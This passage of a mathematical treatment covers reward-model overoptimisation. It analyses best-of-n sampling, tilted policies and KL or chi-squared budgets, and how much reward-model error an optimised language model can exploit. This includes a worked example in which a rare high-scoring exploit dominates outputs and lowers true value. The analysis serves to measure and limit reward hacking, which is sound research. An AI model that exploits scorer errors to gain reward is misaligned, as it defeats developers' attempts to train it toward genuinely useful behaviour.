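Mroueh derives the same formula by turning ranks into exponential variables, and also shows why the formula becomes an upper bound on the KL divergence when scores can tie. Tied answers correspond to an interval of ranks, and merging ranks into intervals cannot increase a KL divergence.

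The formula is not always exact, although several earlier papers on language models had treated it as if it were. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave a counterexample in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, using a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, so it returns the better one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. Its divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

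The gap is smaller for the three answers with errors 0, 1 and 3. If the score ranks them by error, best-of-20 gives the worst answer 64 per cent of the time. Its divergence is 1.76 nats, while the formula gives 2.05. Its exploited error is 1.88, and the largest possible at that divergence, V(1.76), is 2.00. A tester who used the formula would allow for an exploited error of 2.17, which is higher than necessary but safe.

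Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the base policy's likeliest answer. For n = 10,000, the formula is accurate to 0.02 nats if no answer has a probability above 10⁻¹⁰. Long answers often meet this condition, but answers of a few words usually don't. For those cases they propose an estimate based on the probability of the selected answer. They conjecture that its average is never below the true divergence, which they haven't proved but which held in tens of thousands of random trials.

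### How much of V(D) best-of-n reaches

Suppose first that the score ranks answers by their error alone. If the errors are normal, the exploited error of best-of-n is the expected maximum of n normal draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the classical result that this maximum is at most √(2 log n) standard deviations and approaches that value as n grows. This bound equals V at a KL budget of log n. At n = 10,000, the expected maximum is 3.85σ, while a policy with the actual KL divergence of best-of-n could reach 4.05σ.

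| Exploited error at 8.21 nats | Worst fraction | Best-of-10,000 | V(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 1 | 3.71 | 3.85 | 4.05 |
| Exponential, σ = 1 | 8.21 | 8.79 | 10.67 |
| Heavy-tailed, probability x⁻² of exceeding x | 119 | 175 | infinite |
| One-in-a-million exploit, as a share of its error M | 0.4% | 1.0% | 64% |

For normal errors, best-of-n reaches 91 per cent of V at n = 2 and 95 per cent at n = 10,000. For exponential errors, it reaches 82 per cent at n = 10,000. In every row, it reaches more of V than the worst fraction of equal divergence, but it needs more draws. At 8.21 nats, best-of-n takes 10,000 draws, while drawing until an answer passes a known cut-off takes 3,679 on average.

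The shortfall arises because no rule that returns one of n independent draws can multiply an answer's probability by more than n. Such a rule can return an answer only if it is among the draws, which happens with probability at most n times the answer's base probability. By Delbaen's comparison, the rule's exploited error is therefore at most the average error of the worst 1/n of the base policy's answers, which is 3.96σ for n = 10,000 and normal errors. The tilted policy with 8.21 nats has no such limit, and about 40 per cent of the answers it gives are more than 10,000 times as likely as they were under the base policy.

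Suppose the exploit in the last row outranks every other answer, and the scores of ordinary answers vary continuously but contain no error. Best-of-10,000 uses the exploit whenever it appears among the draws, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise it returns a high-ranked ordinary answer. Nearly all of its KL divergence of 8.21 nats comes from choosing among ordinary answers, which adds no error. With the same KL divergence, an optimised policy would leave the proportions of ordinary answers unchanged and use the exploit 64 per cent of the time, multiplying its probability by about 640,000. Best-of-n would need about a million draws and 12.8 nats to use it that often.

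Under best-of-n, a divergence of 8.21 nats therefore means that no answer became more than 10,000 times as likely, but the same divergence in a trained policy does not guarantee this.

Real scores also include true value, so selecting on them raises the error even less. If true value and error are independent and both normal with standard deviation σ, they contribute equally, on average, to the selected answer's high score. Best-of-10,000 then raises each by 3.85σ/√2 = 2.72σ, while the bound V(8.21) is still 4.05σ.

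Best-of-n's multiplier nuⁿ⁻¹ depends only on an answer's rank, whereas the tilted policy's multiplier depends on the size of the score. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, for continuous scores, the two policies are the same in only one case, when the score has a maximum and the gap between that maximum and an answer's score is exponentially distributed. Normal and exponential errors have no maximum, so for them best-of-n always falls short of the tilted policy.

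This may explain a result that Yang and colleagues found striking. They generated random base distributions and used the log probabilities of a second random distribution as rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, best-of-n diverged from the tilted policy by no more than 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. If they made the second distribution by rescaling uniform random numbers, its log probabilities would have almost exactly the exponential shortfall that makes the two policies equal. Other kinds of reward need not give such close agreement.

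### Long answers and exponentially many draws

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about long answers. They assume that the base policy draws the m tokens of an answer independently from one distribution, that the reward is a sum over tokens, and that n = exp(mδ). As m grows, the divergence per token of best-of-n from the tilted policy with a budget of mδ nats tends to zero.

Cramér's theorem explains why. Take the error as the reward, and write I₁ and V₁ for the rate function and exploitable-error curve of a single token. The average error per token of one drawn answer reaches x with probability about exp(−mI₁(x)). Among exp(mδ) draws, the expected number of answers that reach x is therefore about

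exp( m(δ − I₁(x)) ).

This number grows without limit if I₁(x) is below δ and shrinks to zero if I₁(x) is above δ. The best draw's average error is therefore close to V₁(δ), the x at which I₁(x) = δ. Its total error is close to mV₁(δ), which equals V(D) at D = mδ by the rule for sums.

A policy within the budget whose average error is close to V(D) is also close to the tilted policy. If its average error is ε below V(D), the identity behind the Donsker–Varadhan inequality shows that its divergence from the tilted policy is at most tε nats. So if the shortfall per token goes to zero, the divergence per token does too.

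The theorem depends on dividing by m, because with normal errors the total divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy with a budget of log n nats doesn't vanish. It rises from 0.61 nats at n = 100 to 0.89 at n = 10,000, although it falls from 13 to 10 per cent of the budget. Mroueh bounds the total for scores between −M and M, but the bound contains the factor exp(2Mt) − 1, and 2Mt is never smaller than the budget. The bound is therefore at least 8 nats at n = 10 and more than 1,000 nats at n = 10,000, which is too large to be useful.

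Yang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a three-symbol model. The base policy draws the symbols with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the rewards are the logarithms of 2/3, 1/9 and 2/9. Answers are 10 symbols long and the budget is 0.11 nats per symbol, so n = exp(1.1), or about 3. They describe the average composition of the best of three as remarkably close to the tilted policy.

| | Symbol 1 | Symbol 2 | Symbol 3 |
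|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Best of three (approximate) | 30% | 21% | 49% |
| Tilted policy, 0.43 nats | 31% | 21% | 48% |
| Tilted policy, 1.1 nats | 39% | 16% | 45% |

Working out the compositions shows that best-of-3 gets only about halfway to the tilted policy with 1.1 nats. It is very close to the tilted policy with 0.43 nats, which is the KL divergence of best-of-3 under the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. For long answers, the (n − 1)/n term is almost one nat and negligible beside mδ, but for three draws it is more than half of the 1.1-nat budget.

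Even when the tilted policy and best-of-n produce answers with matching compositions, only the tilted policy draws its tokens independently. In a two-token example with best-of-2, Yang and colleagues find that the highest-reward symbol appears in each position 33 per cent of the time. Independent tokens would put it in both positions 11 per cent of the time, but best-of-2 does so only 8 per cent of the time, because an answer with one such token can be selected without a second.

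Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to their model of tokens with short-range dependence. Neither result covers a whole-answer exploit, because its error isn't a sum of local terms.

The number of draws is also a practical obstacle. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer requires 22,026 draws, and a 2,000-token answer requires about 10⁴³. Developers therefore keep n fixed as answers get longer, so the theorem doesn't apply. For errors that are sums of many independent, light-tailed parts, the normal row of the earlier table is the better guide.

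### Softening the choice

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a variant that comes closer to the tilted policy. It draws n answers and returns one of them with probability proportional to exp(t × score). A large t gives ordinary best-of-n, and t = 0 gives the base policy. If t stays fixed while n grows, the result converges to the tilted policy. With 10,000 draws, it still can't use the one-in-a-million exploit more than 1 per cent of the time, because it can only return an answer it has drawn.

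Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give a limit that holds at every n. If scores lie between 0 and R, the divergence of soft best-of-n is at most

log( n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−tR)) ).

For large t, this bound approaches log n, which is slightly looser than the formula for ordinary best-of-n. For moderate t it can be much smaller, such as 4.99 nats with 10,000 draws and tR = 5. The expression inside the logarithm, here 146, also caps how many times more likely any answer can become, so with these settings the exploit would appear in at most 0.015 per cent of answers chosen by soft selection.

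Aminian and colleagues also bound *regret*, the amount by which a policy's average true value falls below the best possible. For ordinary best-of-n, one term of the bound shrinks as n grows, at a rate that depends on the base probability of the top-scoring answers. If those answers are the one-in-a-million exploit, this term alone exceeds R, the largest possible regret, until n passes about 1.5 million. The other term grows with the largest error in the score and doesn't shrink with n, because more draws only make best-of-n more likely to return whatever scores highest. With three million draws, best-of-n would return the exploit 95 per cent of the time.

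## Measured reward frontiers, and the error that training on the proxy reaches

With normal errors, best-of-n reaches 91 to 95 per cent of V(D). Whether anything comes as close with a real language model depends on how its scores are distributed, which has to be found by experiment. Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple posted such an experiment in May 2026 and revised it in December. They measured how far the average *score* can rise at each KL divergence, not how far the error can rise.

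### Estimating the frontier from base-policy answers

Estimating the limit requires no training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues draw 10,000 answers to each prompt from the base policy, score them, and weight each answer in proportion to exp(score/β), where β is the penalty in points per nat. The weighted average score estimates the score of the best policy under that penalty, and the same weights give its KL divergence. Repeating this for values of β from 10 down to 0.01 gives the frontier.

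In the safety task, the language model Zephyr-7B answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and in the summarisation task, the smaller Pythia-1B summarised Reddit posts. The group compared the estimated limit with best-of-n, for n up to 10,000, and with three training methods. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) samples answers from the current policy and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, in steps of limited size. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is similar but scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains without a reward model, on pairs of answers that people have compared.

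| Largest rise in average score | Safety, up to 9.14 nats | Summarisation, up to 7.96 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

Best-of-n lay on or near the frontier at every divergence. The trained policies lay well below it, although each figure in the table is the best of 13 to 18 training configurations. (The group left the two best PPO runs on summarisation out of its main comparison because they were so noisy, and the next best reached 0.187.)

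At the largest divergences, best-of-n agrees with the estimated limit partly because of how the limit is estimated. The estimator only reweights the 10,000 answers it has, so it can't produce a divergence above log 10,000 = 9.21 nats or a score above the best one in the sample. Near that maximum divergence, the estimated limit is little more than the highest of 10,000 scores, which is also what best-of-10,000 returns. If scores were normal, the true limit at 9.21 nats would be 4.29 standard deviations above the mean, while the estimate would be about 3.85. The estimate is much better at moderate divergences, where frontiers from 1,000 and 10,000 answers nearly coincide. It converges slowly only at small penalties, because a few high-scoring answers then get most of the weight. An estimate that is too low would also make the trained policies look closer to the limit than they are.

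The shortfall of the trained policies fits an older finding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. They point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the score, which adds divergence without adding reward.

### The same curve in other coordinates

The main theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives the rise in average score for the policy π that is optimal under penalty β:

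rise in score = β × ( KL(π‖π0) + KL(π0‖π) ).

The sum in brackets is the *Jeffreys divergence*, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. To compare this with V, let X stand for the centred score instead of the error, and let t = 1/β. The optimal policy is then the tilted policy πt, and the first divergence is tΛ′(t) − Λ(t), as before. The second is the average of log(π0/πt) = Λ(t) − tX over the base policy, which equals Λ(t) because X has mean zero there. Their sum is tΛ′(t), and multiplying by β = 1/t gives Λ′(t), which is V at the budget D = KL(πt‖π0).

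The theorem is therefore the formula (D + Λ(t))/t evaluated at the matching tilt. In the three-answer example with t = log 3 ≈ 1.099, the divergences are 0.854 and 0.590 nats. Dividing their sum, 1.444, by t gives 1.314, the value in the earlier table.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues present the Jeffreys divergence, rather than the square root of KL, as what governs the rise in reward. Their theorem is exact for every distribution for which the optimal policy exists, while the square-root law is exact only for normal scores and is otherwise a ceiling or a small-budget approximation. But the theorem doesn't determine how the rise depends on the budget, because β and the second divergence both change along the frontier. At 10 nats, a normal score with variance 1 has divergences of 10 and 10 and a β of 0.22, which gives a rise of 4.47. An exponential score with the same variance has divergences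 of 10 and 1.7 and a β of 1.08, which gives 12.6. Finding these numbers requires Λ, which already gives V directly. The square-root ceiling is still useful when a developer knows only σ and D. It would be more accurate to say that the theorem describes a family of curves that includes the square-root law, which the paper recovers for normal scores.

### A frontier for reward, not for error

A second theorem in the same paper is more useful for measuring error. Write W for an answer's true value and S = W + X for its score, each with its base-policy average subtracted. If a policy is optimal for S at tilt t, the average of any quantity Y rises by

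Cov0( Y, exp(tS) ) / E0[exp(tS)],

where Cov0 is the covariance under the base policy. Setting Y = S gives the reward frontier. Setting Y = X gives the error that optimising the score exploits, and tilting by X instead of S gives the worst case, V.

Computing either error curve requires the true value of every sampled answer, or a substitute for it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no such test because they considered reward hacking already well established, but they suggest using the formula to compare candidate reward models before any training. The theorem is a better source for this comparison than the paper's printed definition of the estimator, which swaps the two scores in one term. The swap did not affect their experiments, where both scores were the same.

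The reward frontier is not a substitute for the error curve. A perfect score has no error at any budget, however steep its frontier. A constant score has a flat frontier, but its error is X = −W, so V(D) equals the greatest fall in true value that D nats allow. For any score, X = S − W, so by subadditivity V(D) is at most the greatest rise in score plus the greatest fall in true value at the same budget. Computing the second term again requires knowing the true value.

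A policy closer to the reward frontier is not necessarily better. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the true value, and found that the true value first rose and then fell as their policies moved away from the base policy. Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the true value. The penalised policies were closer to the frontier for the proxy score, but the increase in score was proxy error.

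### Optimising the score compared with maximising the error

Normal distributions show how far optimising the score falls short of the worst case. Suppose W and X are independent and normal under the base policy, with standard deviations s and σ. Tilting by the score then tilts each of them separately, so the average true value rises by s²t and the average error by σ²t. The score has variance s² + σ², so the divergence is t²(s² + σ²)/2. Setting this equal to D gives t = √(2D)/√(s² + σ²), and the exploited error is

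σ²√(2D) / √(s² + σ²).

The worst-case error is σ√(2D), and the policy reaches a share σ/√(s² + σ²) of it. If s = σ, the share is 1/√2, or 71 per cent, so with σ = 1 and a budget of 8 nats the error is 2.83 instead of 4. If the standard deviation of true value is three times that of the error, the share falls to 32 per cent.

The budget divides between true value and error in proportion to their variances, as it does with the independent errors from flattery and length. Gao and colleagues derived the same proportions for the score itself. They noted that true value would always rise with the score under this model, so the fall they observed needed another explanation.

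Now let true value and error have covariance c. The tilted policy raises the average error by t times the covariance of error and score, which is σ² + c, and the score's variance becomes s² + σ² + 2c. The exploited error is therefore

(σ² + c)√(2D) / √(s² + σ² + 2c).

When true value and error are jointly normal, optimising the score reaches a share of the worst-case error, σ√(2D), equal to the correlation between error and score under the base policy. If true value and error have equal standard deviations (s = σ), this share is 87 per cent when their correlation is 0.5 and 50 per cent when it is −0.5.

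The share can be negative. Suppose a score equals half the true value W, so the error is X = −W/2. Optimising this score raises the true value and pushes the score further below it, making the error more negative. The policy that maximises the error would instead choose the worst answers it could find.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the normal case by looking only at answers whose score exceeds a high threshold. True value makes up a fraction (s² + c)/(s² + σ² + 2c) of such a score, the same fraction as under tilting. They conclude that positive covariance lowers the true value found at a given score. At a given KL budget, however, positive covariance raises true value. With s = 2, σ = 1 and 8 nats, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 reduces true value's share of the score from 80 to 71 per cent. The gain in true value still grows from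 7.2 to 7.6 points, because the score varies more and the same budget raises it further. The exploited error grows faster, from 1.8 to 3.0 points.

True value falls only if s² + c is negative, which means score and true value are negatively correlated under the base policy. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this out by assuming that true value varies more than error does.

### A correlation that breaks down

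If a score and true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, optimising the score never lowers true value. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a score that correlates positively with true value under a base policy. They call it reward hacking when optimising the proxy leaves true value lower than the base policy's. In their four realistic settings, including traffic control and RLHF, the correlation was present at first but broke down during optimisation, and true value ended below its starting level.

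A rare exploit is enough to cause this. Suppose ordinary answers have normally distributed true values with standard deviation 1, and their scores equal their true values. One answer in a million is an exploit, with a true value 5 points below average and a score 10 points above average, an error of 15 points. Score and true value then have a correlation of 0.9999 under the base policy. The next table shows the policy with the highest average score at each budget.

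| Budget D (nats) | Exploit frequency when maximising the score | Exploit frequency when maximising the error | True value when maximising the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 2.0% | 7.1% | +0.93 |
| 3.1 | 21% | 27% | 0.00 |
| 6.8 | 50% | 54% | −1.75 |

True value peaks at about 0.7 nats and is back at the base policy's level by 3.1. The share of the worst-case error rises from 29 per cent in the first row to 93 per cent in the last. At small budgets, the policy can gain more score from good ordinary answers, and at large ones nearly all the remaining gain comes from the exploit. The 71 per cent of the normal case is therefore no guide here. (An actual training run would still have to find the exploit first.)

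If developers knew where true value peaked, they could stop optimising there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect score too far inevitably lowers true value. It also proposes HedgeTune, a method for choosing how strongly to select among sampled answers.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead recommend limiting the chi-squared divergence, and a short derivation shows why it helps. Let r be the correlation between score and true value, and let σS be the score's standard deviation. We can split true value into a part proportional to the score and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it:

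W = (r s/σS) S + remainder.

The remainder has standard deviation s√(1 − r²), and a policy with chi-squared divergence C can lower its average by at most s√((1 − r²)C). If the policy raises the average score by G points, true value therefore rises by at least

r s G/σS − s√((1 − r²)C).

In the exploit example, s√(1 − r²) is only 0.015 points, so with C = 1 nearly all of any rise in score is true value. The policy at 3.1 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 45,000, so the possible loss is 3.2 points, as large as the whole rise in its score. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, chi-squared regularisation often achieved higher true reward than KL regularisation and depended less on the exact penalty weight.

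### What the transfer theorems imply for true value

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the policy that optimises the score with an ideal one that optimises true value under the same penalty. Write EW for the average under the ideal policy. Their Proposition 3 states that the ideal policy's advantage in average true value is

Cov0( W, exp(tW)/E0[exp(tW)] × (1 − exp(tX)/EW[exp(tX)]) ).

The formula comes from applying the covariance theorem to both policies and subtracting the results. The factor exp(tX) is the extra weight an answer receives because its score is too high. The paper concludes from this factor that the loss of true value grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β.

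That conclusion is too strong. If error and true value are independent, the factor in brackets averages zero at every level of true value, so the loss is zero at every penalty. If they are jointly normal with covariance c, the loss is −ct, which is linear in 1/β and is a gain when c is positive. In the exploit example, the loss does grow roughly exponentially, from 0.1 points at β = 0.95 to 3.2 points at β = 0.67, but then levels off as the exploit comes to dominate the policy's outputs.

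An independent error still does harm, because at equal penalties the policy that optimises the score diverges further in KL from the base policy than the ideal policy does. At equal KL budgets, with normal distributions, it gains only s/√(s² + σ²) as much true value as the ideal policy, which is 71 per cent if s = σ.

The same paper's Proposition 4 bounds the loss by a constant times the root-mean-square difference between the score and the true value under the base policy. If the score and true value both lie between −B and B, the constant can be as large as exp(2B/β)/β. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 5 billion, so at weak penalties the bound can be large even when the average error is small.

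Mroueh reaches true value from the other direction, by subtracting a correction from the rise in score:

rise in true value ≤ rise in score − (1/t) log EW[exp(tX)].

The error that optimising the score exploits is the rise in score minus the rise in true value, so the inequality gives a lower bound on this error. With independent normal errors, the bound is σ²t/2, half the actual exploited error of σ²t.

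To explain why true value can peak and then fall, Mroueh also assumes that the score is sub-Gaussian and that the correction is at least δ times the ideal policy's divergence, for some fixed δ > 0. True value then rises by at most a square-root term minus a term proportional to that divergence. With independent normal errors, however, true value never falls. The correction grows like t and the ideal policy's divergence like t², so the second assumption fails once t exceeds σ²/(δs²). The explanation works only for errors that grow faster than this as the policy moves away, and whether a given reward model has such errors must be measured.

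For best-of-n, Mroueh bounds the exploited error without requiring a tilted policy. If score and true value never differ by more than ε, the exploited error is at most 2ε times the largest change in the probability of any set of answers. That change is at most 0.70 for n = 10 and approaches 1 as n grows. The bound is helpful when every error is small, but not in the exploit example, where ε would have to be about 15 points.

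### Averaging reward models, and errors that comparisons miss

Averaging several reward models reduces the part of the error that they don't share, but leaves the shared part unchanged. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as the number of models n grows, the true value of the resulting policy approaches that of a policy trained on the models' common mean, at a rate of 1/√n. In the independent normal case with s = σ = 1, averaging four models halves σ. This halves the worst-case error and reduces the error exploited by optimising the score by more than two-thirds, from 0.71√(2D) to 0.22√(2D).

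A shared error can also be undetectable from the training data. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider a case where people compare step-by-step answers only with each other, and direct answers only with each other. A reward model could add M points to every step-by-step answer and subtract M from every direct one without changing its prediction for any of these comparisons. If the base policy gives each kind half the time, this error is M times the fair coin from earlier, and a policy can exploit it fully with log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of KL divergence.

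The paper calls for reward models that learn how strongly people prefer one answer to another, as well as which one they prefer. In this example, learning the strength of preferences would not remove the error if people still compared step-by-step answers only with each other, and direct answers only with each other. Comparing a step-by-step answer with a direct one would reveal the error.
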